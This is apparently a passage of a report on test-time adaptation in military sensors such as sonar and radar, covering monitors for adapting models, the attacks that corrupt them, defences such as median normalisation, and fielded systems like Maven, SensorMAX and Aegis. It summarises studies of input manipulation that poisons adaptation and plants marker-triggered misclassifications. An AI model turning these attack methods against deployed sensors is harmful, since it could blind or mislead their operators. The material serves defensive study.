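Another option is to compare the adapting model with a frozen copy or with a second adapting model. If two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. For example, TENT raised accuracy by 40 points on CIFAR-10-C images with severe impulse noise, so the frozen and adapted models must have disagreed on at least 40 per cent of those images, mostly because the adaptation had succeeded. Two models trained on the same data can also make the same confident error, which comparing them would not reveal.

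### A test for a model that keeps changing

Repeated testing creates false alarms of its own. A test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, applied to 100 independent batches, has a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore use confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all times together with a chosen probability. Their monitor raises an alarm if

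lower bound on average error in use > upper bound on error before deployment + tolerance

In most of the tests, the tolerance was 5 percentage points and the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20 per cent.

To bound the error without labels from the field, the monitor marks a prediction as suspect if the model's uncertainty, 1 minus the largest class probability, exceeds a threshold. It also needs labelled calibration examples from before deployment. Then

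error in use ≥ share of suspect predictions in use − share of calibration predictions that were suspect but correct

If 45 per cent of predictions in use are suspect, and 10 per cent of calibration predictions were suspect but correct, the error rate is at least 35 per cent, before allowing for limited data. This lower bound can be wrong if the model becomes uncertain about many inputs that it still classifies correctly.

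The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Suppose 12 per cent of predictions in use are suspect, but the model is confidently wrong about another 40 per cent of its inputs. The lower bound on the error rate is then 2 per cent, which is valid because the true rate is at least 40 per cent, but too low to trigger an alarm.

Because TENT makes a model more confident over time, the monitor runs each updated model on 1,000 labelled calibration examples and chooses a new threshold. In tests with four adaptation methods, it raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or on satellite images from successive years, where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. On images with severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 batches for every method.

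Schirmer and colleagues also forced a collapse by giving TENT a very large step size on mildly noisy images. After a few updates, the model assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. The labelled examples probably allowed the monitor to detect the collapse. A collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong, so the best threshold marks nearly every prediction as suspect.

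A sensor could also test each updated model on stored, labelled clips, as it could after adding a target to its library. This would catch collapse and forgetting even when the model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, but it would miss errors that occur only in conditions the clips don't include.

The monitor failed under severe shifts when used with two methods that adapt only the last layer, because their updates made the model's uncertainty too similar for correct and incorrect predictions. Distance to the nearest class prototype was a better signal for those methods, so designers have to choose a signal that suits the adaptation method.

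The alarm also gets slower as a deployment goes on, because the monitor averages the error over the whole deployment. Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 60 per cent. Even with every label available, the average would take about 1,100 more batches to pass 15 per cent, which is four days for the sonar at 64 clips per batch. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. Their guarantee also assumes that inputs are independent, but consecutive clips of one ship are not.

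### People who check detections

A person can find confident errors that the model's own outputs do not reveal. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, by Garcia-Rubio and Heck, describes work with the US Army Research Laboratory in which users correct a camera system's detections of targets such as tanks and people. The method combines the images, the system's confidence and the corrections into a Drift Avoidance Value for each type of target. Users can tell from this value when recognition is getting worse. The system was originally trained on thousands of images, and operator-led retraining with 200 corrected ones raised its accuracy by 3 per cent. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if accuracy was near 80 per cent and the test used 200 images, chance alone could easily change the result by three points.

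If people review only doubtful detections, they miss the confident errors, so some checks have to be random. If one in 20 confident detections is wrong, a random sample of 59 of them has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. People also have to examine some images in which the system detected nothing, to find targets it missed. An unattended sonar without a link can store clips for these checks, but nobody can review them until it reconnects or returns.

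## Experiments with deliberately manipulated inputs

A frozen sonar processes each clip separately, so a misleading sound from an opponent may make it misclassify the clip containing that sound but doesn't change its classifications of other ships. An adapting sonar also learns from the misleading sound, so the opponent can cause errors on clips they didn't tamper with.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, identified two ways a manipulated input can affect how a model processes other inputs. If the method normalises with batch statistics, the manipulated input shifts the mean and variance used to normalise everything else in its batch. If the method also updates parameters, the input affects later batches too.

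### Fooling one answer or changing the model

Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, compared temporary and lasting effects in a simulated radio network. A transmitter listened briefly at the start of each time slot, and a neural network decided whether the channel was free. An attacker sent short bursts during the listening periods to make a free channel look busy. Throughput, as a share of what a perfect detector would achieve, fell from 98.96 to 3.13 per cent. Jamming the data transmissions with the same energy would have reduced it to 41.67 per cent.

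The attacker could instead send bursts only while the transmitter was collecting data to retrain its network, which reduced throughput to 87.27 per cent. This did about an eighth as much harm per time slot, but the harm continued after the attacker stopped. The attacker falsified the received signals but not the labels, so correct labels from an operator would not necessarily protect a sensor that retrains on manipulated recordings.

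Attacks also differ in their aim. Some raise the error rate on all inputs, which makes the sensor useless but may alert its owner. A targeted attack causes a chosen error on chosen inputs. For example, it could make a sonar classify one submarine as a cargo ship while still classifying other traffic correctly.

### How much the attacker has to know

Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the model's current parameters and could read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. By manipulating 10 of the 200 ImageNet-C images in a batch, the attacker made the model give a chosen wrong answer for another, unaltered image in at least 92.8 per cent of attempts against each of the six adaptation methods tested. When the attacker instead manipulated 20 images to raise errors across all the unaltered ones, TENT's error rate on those images rose from 45 to 75 per cent.

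Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such assumptions exaggerate the risk. Their attacker knew only the starting parameters and the answers to its own inputs, but still raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 20 to 74 per cent. But the error rates of ROID and CoTTA, a method that learns from a slowly averaged copy of the model, never exceeded 21 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the frozen model. On ImageNet-C, all four adaptation methods tested made fewer errors than the frozen model under every attack.

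An attacker can also do harm without knowing any parameters or altering any input. In *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024), the attacker only chose which ordinary images the model received, favouring those it already misclassified. This raised the error of all seven adaptation methods tested. On CIFAR-10-C, they all still had much lower error than the frozen model. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar test with 100 classes, six of the seven had lower error than the frozen model before the attack, but all seven had higher error after it. The attacker needed labelled images, the model's answers and prolonged control of the input.

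A method's resistance to one attack does not reliably predict its resistance to another. On CIFAR-10-C, the strongest attack by Su and colleagues raised EATA's error by 27 percentage points and ROID's by only 3. The attack by Hoang and colleagues raised EATA's error by 5 points and ROID's by 9.

### Errors on marked images only

Nguyen and Nguyen tested a more selective attack in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (May 2026). The attacker tried to make the model give a chosen wrong answer only for images that carried a marker, such as a patch on an object in front of a camera. The attacker knew the model's starting parameters, but not the adaptation method, its settings or anyone else's images. In the main tests, the attacker supplied 100 of the 200 images in each batch.

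The attack targeted TENT, EATA and three related methods, all of which use batch statistics and adjust the normalisation layers. The table shows the percentage of marked images that received the chosen label, as a range across the five methods. Without the attack, this figure never exceeded 4 per cent.

| Test images | Marked with a faint wave pattern | Marked with patches in the corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
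| CIFAR-10-C | 90–96 | 79–93 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67–81 | 88–93 |
| ImageNet-C | 95–97 | 88–92 |

These rates depend on the network and on how much of the batch the attacker controls. On CIFAR-10-C, using a larger network reduced the wave pattern's success rate to between 41 and 76 per cent. When the attacker's share of each batch varied at random between 10 and 50 per cent, success averaged about 60 per cent, and when the share was usually close to 10 per cent, it averaged about 38 per cent. Success also rose with the severity of the image corruption. Against TENT on CIFAR-100-C, it was 55 per cent at the lowest severity and 77 per cent at the highest, so the model was most vulnerable in the conditions where adaptation is most useful.

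Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how normal the model's other predictions looked. The attack barely changed the mix of answers. Its KL divergence from the mix without an attack was 0.006, where zero means the two are identical. An earlier type of attack, which affects a whole class, produced a divergence of more than 0.03.

The attack was less well hidden on two other measures, the spread of the model's confidence and how consistently the model classified slightly altered copies of the same image. The attack scored about the same on both as a version with no concealment. A monitor that tracks only the mix of answers would probably miss this attack, while one that compares altered copies might notice it. The three measures do not test whether predictions are correct, so they do not show how many unmarked images the model got wrong.

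### What a sonar's opponent controls

The image studies included no sonar or radar data, and the radios were simulated, so none of these success rates applies directly to a deployed sensor. Attackers would also lose some of their advantages at sea. A navy is unlikely to publish its sonar's parameters, although an opponent might recover an unattended sensor and copy them. A passive sonar also sends no replies, whereas the attacks tested by Su and colleagues and by Hoang and colleagues relied on the model's outputs. Radios reveal more because successful transmissions can be followed by acknowledgements. In the simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues, the attacker used these to learn when to act, even though it was in a different place from its target and received different signals than the target did.

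Sonar inputs are also harder to manipulate precisely than images. Most of the image attacks adjust individual pixels, but a sound reaches the hydrophone after echoes and losses that the opponent cannot measure exactly. These distortions would probably spoil a finely tuned manipulation, though they would do less to stop an opponent who only chooses which ordinary ship noises reach the sonar.

In other ways a sonar is easier to attack than a shared image service, where the attacker's images are mixed with other users' images. One loud ship close to a hydrophone can supply every clip for as long as it stays, and an attacker who fills several batches in a row does not need to know where each one begins. Keeping the update rule secret may not help much, since Nguyen and Nguyen succeeded against five methods without knowing which one the model used. But their attack requires the attacker's inputs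 and the marked input to share a batch, which is less likely when a batch covers only 80 seconds of sound.

The simplest attack is to keep a vessel near the sensor, which requires almost no knowledge of the system. The adaptive rejection threshold of Hu and colleagues depends on the latest 600 scores, which cover 50 minutes of five-second clips. A vessel that stays nearby for that long supplies all 600. If its scores are high, it can raise the threshold and make later unknown ships easier to accept, much as a strong radar echo masks a nearby target. The threshold's fixed upper limit determines how much harm the attack can do.

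### Robust statistics

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the batch mean in each normalisation layer with the median. They proved that a single manipulated input can move the mean any distance, while manipulated inputs can move the median only a limited distance if they make up less than half of the batch.

When 40 of the 200 images in a CIFAR-10-C batch were manipulated, using the median cut the success rate of targeted attacks on TENT from 72 to 18 per cent. On ImageNet-C, with 20 manipulated images, it cut the rate from 91 per cent to under 1 per cent. Without an attack, using medians raised the error of plain batch statistics on ImageNet-C only slightly, from 66.6 to 69.6 per cent.

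The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen still succeeded 72 to 84 per cent of the time against MedBN on CIFAR-10-C. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only attackers who supply less than half of the batch, because their attacker supplied exactly half. MedBN also computes the variance by averaging the squared distances from the median, so extreme inputs can distort the variance. Park and colleagues tried using medians for both the centre and the variance, which resisted attacks well but made the model much less accurate. The requirement that most of the batch be unmanipulated is a serious weakness for a sonar, since a single ship can supply the entire batch.

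Another option is to rely more on the statistics stored before deployment, which an opponent in the field cannot change. Wu and colleagues blended these with the batch statistics and used only the stored ones in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C, this roughly halved the success of targeted attacks with little loss of accuracy. Using stored statistics in every layer would stop inputs from affecting one another through normalisation. For a ship sonar, there is reason to do this even without an attacker, because batch statistics fail when all the clips come from one ship.

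### Limits on each update

Su and colleagues added protections one at a time to a model that minimises entropy, as TENT does. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C with two kinds of manipulated image, one designed to produce confident wrong answers and the other uncertain ones. The table shows the percentage of errors on other users' images.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Uncertain answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
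| Frozen model | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Entropy minimisation, no protection | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Also skips uncertain images | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also trains altered copies to agree | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Also averages parameters slowly | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Also restores random parameters | 20.4 | 20.3 |

With the first three protections, the model did about as well under attack as TENT does when it isn't attacked. Skipping uncertain images did little against attacks that produce confident errors. The attack from May 2026 also gets past such filters, because the model's predictions had even lower entropy, meaning more confidence, on the manipulated images than on ordinary ones.

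Slow averaging also reduced the success of that attack, to about 13 per cent, but a simple change to the manipulated images raised it again to about 41 per cent. Averaging mainly protects against short attacks. If each batch covers 80 seconds and contributes 0.1 per cent to the average, an opponent who controls every batch needs over 15 hours to account for half of the average. A ship that can wait could manage this more easily than one passing by.

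In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) make several altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it, and discard the version whose prediction agrees least with the rest. The model then adapts to a weighted average of the remaining predictions. They report better resistance to attacks on three image collections, with competitive accuracy on clean images. The method relies on blurring to weaken the manipulation, but if an opponent plays a genuine recording of a tanker, all the altered copies will still sound like a tanker.

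### Frozen features and resets

Designers can also limit how much the adapting part contributes to the answer. In the sonar of Hu and colleagues, the adapting network supplies one eleventh of the final class probability. Suppose an opponent has made that network completely certain of a wrong type. If the rest of the system gives the correct type a probability f_c and the wrong type f_w, the final answer is wrong only when

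(10/11) f_w + 1/11 > (10/11) f_c, or f_c − f_w < 0.1

The opponent can therefore change only answers that were already close. The limit does not cover the adaptive rejection threshold or the spectral correction, which also adapts and alters the sound before it reaches the frozen encoders.

A reset to the source model removes any changes the opponent has caused. If the sensor resets every 1,000 batches and each batch lasts 80 seconds, the effect of an attack could last up to 22 hours, and an opponent who was still nearby could then start again. In the tests by Su and colleagues, restoring a few random parameters at each step helped on its own, but combining it with the other protections gave no further gain (last row of the table).

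### The frozen model as a fixed target

Freezing the model prevents attacks that work through adaptation, but it gives opponents a fixed target. An opponent with a copy of the model can search for a signal that fools it, then use that signal against every sensor with the same model until engineers replace it. The burst attack that reduced the radio's throughput to 3.13 per cent did not depend on retraining. Su and colleagues point out that many conventional attacks have to query the same model repeatedly, which is impossible if each query changes it.

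Their results partly support this argument. Against EATA on CIFAR-10-C, images prepared on the starting model raised the error to at most 24 per cent, while an attacker who used the model's answers to update its copy raised it to 45 per cent. An opponent cannot get such answers from a passive sonar. But images prepared on the starting model still raised TENT's error to 63 per cent, and Nguyen and Nguyen prepared their whole attack on the starting model. Adaptation alone is therefore unreliable protection against an opponent who has an old copy of the model.

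A sensor can also be unpredictable without learning from its inputs. Sagduyu and colleagues had the transmitter make a few deliberately wrong decisions, which misled the attacker's model of its behaviour and raised throughput from 3.13 to 76.04 per cent. This works only if the attacker learns by watching the transmitter's decisions, and would not help if the attacker had captured a copy of the model to study directly.

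## Field trials and systems in service

In most of the laboratory experiments, adapting models learned from their own predictions. The systems that armed forces and their suppliers have described publicly mostly rely on people to collect and label new examples and retrain the model. The big recent change is that retraining now takes days instead of months, and in one trial it took minutes. The main argument for adapting is that frozen recognisers have failed when the place, the weather or the target changed.

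### Confident and mostly wrong

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. An experimental recogniser had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson estimated that the recogniser was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate was 90 per cent.

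The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the failure. The change in angle alone might have caused it, as it did in Shaya's tests on radar images of vehicles.

Most self-adapting methods would not have fixed this failure, though people often cite such failures as a reason to let recognisers adapt. The recogniser needed correct labels from an outside source, because about three-quarters of its own pseudo-labels would have been wrong. A filter like EATA's would probably have let most of them through because the model was so confident.

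### Project Maven leaves the desert

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the first users, special operations troops in Somalia, thought the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, although more than half of its detections were still wrong.

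The models became good enough in desert conditions but failed elsewhere. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Bloomberg's figures, which the Kyiv Independent repeats, are a little higher. Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers.

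It is unclear exactly what these percentages measure. Manson says the Maven team itself struggled to test accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for people. A score for finding tanks also leaves out false alarms, which had been a large part of the trouble in Somalia. But a fall from a usable level to 30 per cent or less, in two countries and for reasons visible in the pictures, is good evidence of distribution shift.

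To repair the models in Ukraine, the Americans moved satellites, collected images of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers train new versions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes this retraining as happening overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both can be true, because one training run may take a night while collecting the images and repeating the process takes weeks. Russia invaded in February 2022, and Kraus reports that by May an American corps was regularly passing on possible targets with Maven's help, up to 267 in one day. Those three months also included other technical repairs.

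Maven also had trouble with labelling. It first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial companies did better, to varying degrees, and the agency that now oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Operator-led retraining also depends on careful labels, which tired people on a mission may not supply.

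Since 2023 the Pentagon has been gathering images of Chinese vessels to try to have training data ready before it is needed. A model trained on these images recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the most senior US military officer, but Manson says that accuracy at sea is still too low. On boats with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking, and a second lens would probably reduce these interruptions more than further training would.

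### Ukraine and the painted trucks

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that Russian and Ukrainian drones could do tasks they had been trained for but could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition range increased from 300 metres in earlier Ukrainian systems to an average of 1 kilometre in combat in newer ones. It adds that the models need continuous updates from real-world data because opponents keep changing how they hide.

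In 2026, Russian forces painted bold stripes on trucks. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the paint makes a truck look unlike the classifier's training images. Engineers would need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern. They may already have done so, since RFE/RL describes a more recent truck with black and white swirls.

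Neither account gives a measured failure rate for the stripes, so the only evidence of their effect is expert opinion. The mechanism is plausible, though, because the stripes are a deliberate change in how a known class looks, which a model cannot infer from unlabelled data alone.

Humphreys points out that a person can easily recognize a truck despite its paint, so an operator watching the video can label it correctly at once, which is not the case with sonar. Collecting video of enough different trucks is harder. Two minutes of video at 25 frames a second contain 3,000 pictures, but if they all show one truck, the model learns little from them about other trucks. Hashemi and colleagues found something similar with ship noise: adding more ships helped more than adding more hours of sound.

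### Underwater drones: from months to days

The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. The updates are needed because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, according to Alex Campbell of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by the software company Latent AI. The project tested its new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily reports that the project cut update time by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days.

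Later figures from a supplier do not quite agree. Domino Data Lab (2024) announced in June that retraining had gone from months to weeks. The company's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports that retraining went from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. The deployment figure is a cut of 97 per cent, which matches the one from the exercise. "Weeks" may be loose wording, or it may describe routine work, which tends to be slower than a closely watched exercise.

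Much of the saving probably came from separating software updates from the drones' hardware maintenance schedule. Domino explains that the two used to be tied together, so a better model could not be installed until the vehicle came back. Separating them would have saved months even if training had not become any faster.

Distributed teams, not the drones' users in the field, retrain these models on a Domino Data Lab platform in a government cloud, so AMMO is closer to fast engineering than to adaptation by the sensor. Verdict quotes a Navy commander, Eli Ford, as saying that the new models trained against "an expanded threat environment". His statement describes the training data, not how many mines the new models find. The Navy was satisfied enough to continue, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports the award that paid for the next stage.

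### SensorMAX: from days to minutes

Lockheed Martin and the US Navy tried a much faster cycle in July 2026 during RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise near Hawaii. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes the procedure, which went as follows:

1. Two MH-60R helicopters flew missions against an undersea threat and dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that carry underwater microphones.
2. The SensorMAX software analysed the sound, helped the crews to identify targets and sent information to a ground station.
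3. When a new target turned up, operators on the ground labelled its sound.
4. They retrained the model with the new examples, which took less than five minutes each time.
5. They sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted data link.

The small size of the update helps explain the speed. Lockheed Martin says that a SensorMAX classifier is less than a megabyte and that it can train one on consumer-grade graphics cards. A megabyte takes 80 seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second and holds 250,000 parameters at 32-bit precision. The company also describes a large "foundation model" of spectral data beneath the classifier. That model probably stays fixed while operators retrain only the small classifier, much as Haigh proposed for radio. If so, the fixed features would limit which submarines the operators can add.

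Lockheed Martin published the retraining time and the number of sonobuoys that a crew can monitor at once, which is eight, double what older equipment allows. It did not publish the system's accuracy on new or old targets, or its false alarm rate. It also did not report how many new sounds the operators added, how many examples they used, or how they established what had made each sound.

The five minutes cover only the retraining. Before that, someone has to notice that a sound is new and identify it, which may take much longer for a quiet submarine. Afterwards, someone should test the new classifier on the old targets, because even retraining this brief can make it worse at recognizing them. Lockheed Martin does not mention such a test.

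The missing false alarm rate matters just as much to the crew. If SensorMAX cut the sound from eight sonobuoys into five-second clips, it would classify 5,760 clips an hour. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would then give the crew 58 false contacts an hour, and a rate of 0.01 per cent would give them about one every two hours. Doubling the number of sonobuoys also doubles the false alarms unless the rate falls, so eight feeds are an improvement only if the crew can handle the resulting contacts.

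Lockheed Martin says the exercise proves that helicopters with this software detect and track threats faster and more effectively than traditional methods. The company describes no comparison with other crews or older software working on the same targets, which that conclusion would need. The coverage by Peck and Military & Aerospace Electronics relies on the company's account and adds no independent measurements.

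This demonstration did show that a sound labelled by a person on the ground could be used to update a classifier on board a helicopter, with the data link, security checks and software all working outside a laboratory. But measuring error rates takes far more encounters than an exercise usually provides. A recogniser that misses one submarine in four, for example, still has a 6 per cent chance of finding ten in a row. Companies also choose which results to announce, so one announced success is weak evidence of how often similar trials fail. The easiest remedy would be to run the recordings from the exercise through the classifier before and after each update and publish both scores.

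### Radar flights in 2025

A year earlier, the same company flew an imaging radar off the west coast of the United States. Lockheed Martin (2025) reports that the system classified ships in near real time on small computers in the field, without using the cloud or a ground station. The company promises "unprecedented accuracy" but gives no figure.

These flights are weaker evidence about adaptation than the sonar trial. Lockheed Martin credits "tools for rapid retraining" for the recogniser, but does not say that anyone retrained it between flights or that the flights included any kind of ship absent from its training data.

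The software also redirected the radar based on what it had detected, which may be the more interesting part. The experiments with camera settings suggest that a recogniser that does badly at one angle can gain more from a second look at a better angle than from any change to its parameters. The company doesn't report whether the second look changed any answers.

### What Aegis learns, and where

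Aegis is the system that connects the radars and weapons of American destroyers. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) opens with the claim that Aegis "learns from every mission" and continuously adapts. The process it goes on to describe is less automatic:

1. The ship's mission data are downloaded and go to the company's AI centre.
2. Specialists there analyse them with machine-learning tools.
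3. They update files of "weights", the parameters of the system's learned components.
4. With the new files, the radar gets better at separating real threats from other tracks.

The analysis and update used to take weeks by hand and now take hours. The parameters therefore change between missions, after people ashore have worked on the data. Lockheed Martin and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ship with a kit of extra processors and software, which the company was still developing in April 2026. The company expects the kit to allow learning in almost real time. Chomsky, in *Lockheed Martin advances AI-enabled Aegis system to counter drone threats*, describes the system as refining its performance in real time, without clearly distinguishing the current updates between missions from the planned learning on the ship.

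The company does not name anyone who approves new weights before a ship uses them. It acknowledges that updates to combat software require extensive certification and testing, but says that the weights sit on a baseline that has already passed and that automated tests check the rest. This is reasonable for the code around the model but less reassuring for the model itself, because new weights can change which tracks the radar treats as threats as much as new code can.

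The Navy and Lockheed Martin used the approach earlier, during the fighting in the Red Sea, when they developed updates with AI for destroyers that were shooting down missiles and drones. The updates helped operators to filter out false alarms, according to Aerospace America's *Lockheed's AI factory*. A filter that removes false tracks can also remove real ones. If it discards 99 per cent of the false tracks but also 1 per cent of the missiles, the screen is much less cluttered but no longer shows every missile. Judging such an update therefore requires checking how many real tracks it removes, as well as how much it reduces workload.

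### How an aircraft gets a new threat library

Military aircraft carry receivers that warn the crew when a radar is tracking them. The receiver measures the frequency, duration and repetition rate of the radar's pulses, and compares these values with a recognition library called the mission data file. The file also holds the response to each threat, such as a type of jamming. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, describes identification by this method as essentially a memory game.

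A new entry starts when an intercepted signal matches nothing on record. Analysts study the signal and store their findings in a shared database. Other specialists use the data to work out what distinguishes the emitter and build a model of it. Programmers turn the model into a new mission data file, testers check it, and maintenance crews load it onto each aircraft. Vedula and colleagues asked the people responsible how long each step takes.

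| Step | Emergency | Typical | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Store and share the findings | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Model the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the new file | Within a week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Load it on to aircraft | 2 days | 3 days | 18 months or never |

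These are estimates from interviews, not measured times. The table leaves out testing, which takes hours for a mission data file but typically 6 to 12 months for the aircraft's own software. The file can describe only the kinds of signal and response that the software was designed for. Anything else requires a software update, which can take two years. Programmers sometimes avoid the wait by writing a workaround into the file to produce the right behaviour, but the workaround can conflict with the next software update.

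### Seconds for some threats, months for others

RAND's best-known finding is that reprogramming must take seconds to minutes. It applies to the hardest of four situations that Vedula and colleagues distinguish.

| | Less capable opponent | Advanced opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing in peacetime | A year or more is acceptable | Weeks to months |
| During a mission | Hours to days | Seconds to minutes |

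The last case arises because software-controlled radars can generate a new waveform during a mission and quickly switch to another. A library compiled beforehand cannot contain these waveforms. Vedula and colleagues conclude that aircraft will eventually need what they call cognitive electronic warfare, in which onboard machine-learning programs recognise the new signal and choose a response in flight.

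The study supports this with four case studies, none of which reports a trial of the technology it examines. They cover learning programs, systems for moving and storing data, flight software made of separately replaceable parts, and more powerful computers on aircraft. Two invented scenarios, an attack on air defences in Kaliningrad and a mission in the Arctic, compare today's process with faster updates and with learning on board. The study makes a good argument about what the Air Force needs, but it does not show that a receiver can learn an unfamiliar radar in seconds without confusing it with something else, and the radio and radar experiments give reason to doubt that it can.

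The obstacles are mostly organisational. Nearly every step involves manual work, so speeding up one step only moves the backlog to another. At the typical times given above, the steps after collection take about seven months in total, and eliminating signal analysis would save at most four days, or 2 per cent.

Staff and computers are scarce, so some entries wait months to reach the shared database and simulations queue for old machines. Flying units have few intelligence specialists, and these are mostly junior and often lack access to the databases they need. Each type of receiver uses different parameters, so a solution for one aircraft has to be adapted before it will work in another. Courtat and colleagues describe the same difficulty at Thales.

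Software is another obstacle. On most aircraft, nobody can replace one software function by itself, so a small fix means rechecking the security, safety and airworthiness of the whole system. Vedula and colleagues therefore want software split into separate packages. This would shorten the wait for ordinary updates even if onboard learning never works.

This research ended in September 2021, and later announcements suggest that the ordinary process has become faster. By June 2024, the Air Force officer who had set a goal of three hours thought it was achievable. Three hours would be fast enough for three of the four situations but too slow for the last, which calls for a five-minute update.

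A receiver may not always need the new entry so quickly. It could warn the crew that an unknown radar is behaving as if it were tracking them, and identify the radar later. That would cause some needless evasive action, but a wrong entry written in flight could do more harm if it led the receiver to treat a missile's radar as harmless.

### Incidents

None of these accounts of SensorMAX, Project AMMO, Aegis, Maven or Air Force reprogramming attributes an incident to a recogniser that changed in the field. The failures they describe came from models that had not yet adapted. This is weak evidence that adaptation is safe, because the accounts are company announcements, interviews and press reports rather than accident records, and an armed force would have good reason to keep such an incident secret.

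The failures seen in the laboratory have also had few chances to occur in the field. People supply the labels for SensorMAX and Maven, and specialists ashore update Aegis, so these models cannot collapse by learning from their own answers. An operator might still label a fishing boat as a submarine, or an update might make the classifier forget an old target, and the error might go unnoticed until a contact is missed weeks later.

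Investigators would need the previous classifier, the labels and the recording to trace the missed contact to the update. Lockheed Martin advertises that SensorMAX keeps a full record of where its data came from, which would supply part of this evidence. Investigators would also have to know that a contact was missed, and if it was a submarine, they might never find out.

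## Tests, rules and the dispute over learning after approval

A test before deployment measures the error rate of one version of the model. If the sensor then adapts, the model changes, and the measured error rate may no longer apply.

### Too many models to test

Suppose a sonar updates its classifier after every 64 five-second clips, and each batch comes from either a tanker or a cargo ship. If the order of the updates matters, n batches can lead to 2ⁿ different models. After 20 batches, or less than two hours of sound, there are 1,048,576 possible models. Testing each one for a minute would take two years. After 60 batches there are more than 10¹⁸ possible models, and real batches differ in far more than two ways.

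The number of possible models depends on the design. Ridge regression stores only running sums, so the order of the batches doesn't affect the model. If all tanker batches were identical and all cargo ship batches were identical, 20 batches could produce only 21 different models, one for each possible number of tanker batches.

Nobody can test a frozen model on every possible sound, so engineers test it on a sample of clips and estimate its error rate from the results. An adapting model could still be approved despite the huge number of possibilities, but engineers would have to sample whole histories, meaning long sequences of clips in a realistic order.

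### Haigh's argument for approving the process

In a webinar for radio and radar engineers in June 2026, Haigh argued that testers should validate the learning process, because the learned model changes after deployment. She has worked on such systems for several defence companies, so she knows the equipment well but also has a professional interest in seeing it accepted.

Haigh argues that radio equipment routinely meets something new, whereas robots rarely do because engineers can model their surroundings fairly well. Some rare signals may also be lethal before a receiver has observed them several times. A radar might, for example, save one waveform for guiding missiles in wartime. The receiver often has no link, little data and little supervision, so Haigh concludes that it must be able to learn from a single observation.

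She proposes to make this possible by combining data with scientific and engineering knowledge. For example, a radar that sends a pulse every millisecond can measure distances without ambiguity only up to 150 kilometres, because an echo from farther away arrives after the next pulse has left. A receiver can calculate this limit from one short intercept, which gives some indication of the radar's purpose even if the receiver cannot identify the radar.

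The premises are plausible, especially for radars that can generate new waveforms in software, but the slides contain no trial of a receiver that learns this way. A single decoy can mislead a receiver that learns from one observation. If the first encounter is fatal, learning from it helps only other aircraft, and only if the recording reaches them. The argument is better suited to signals that an aircraft can meet a few times and survive.

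Haigh also advises engineers to move in small steps from looking up known signals towards full learning in unknown conditions. That advice puts her closer to people who want tight limits on adaptation than her main argument suggests.

### How to test a learning process

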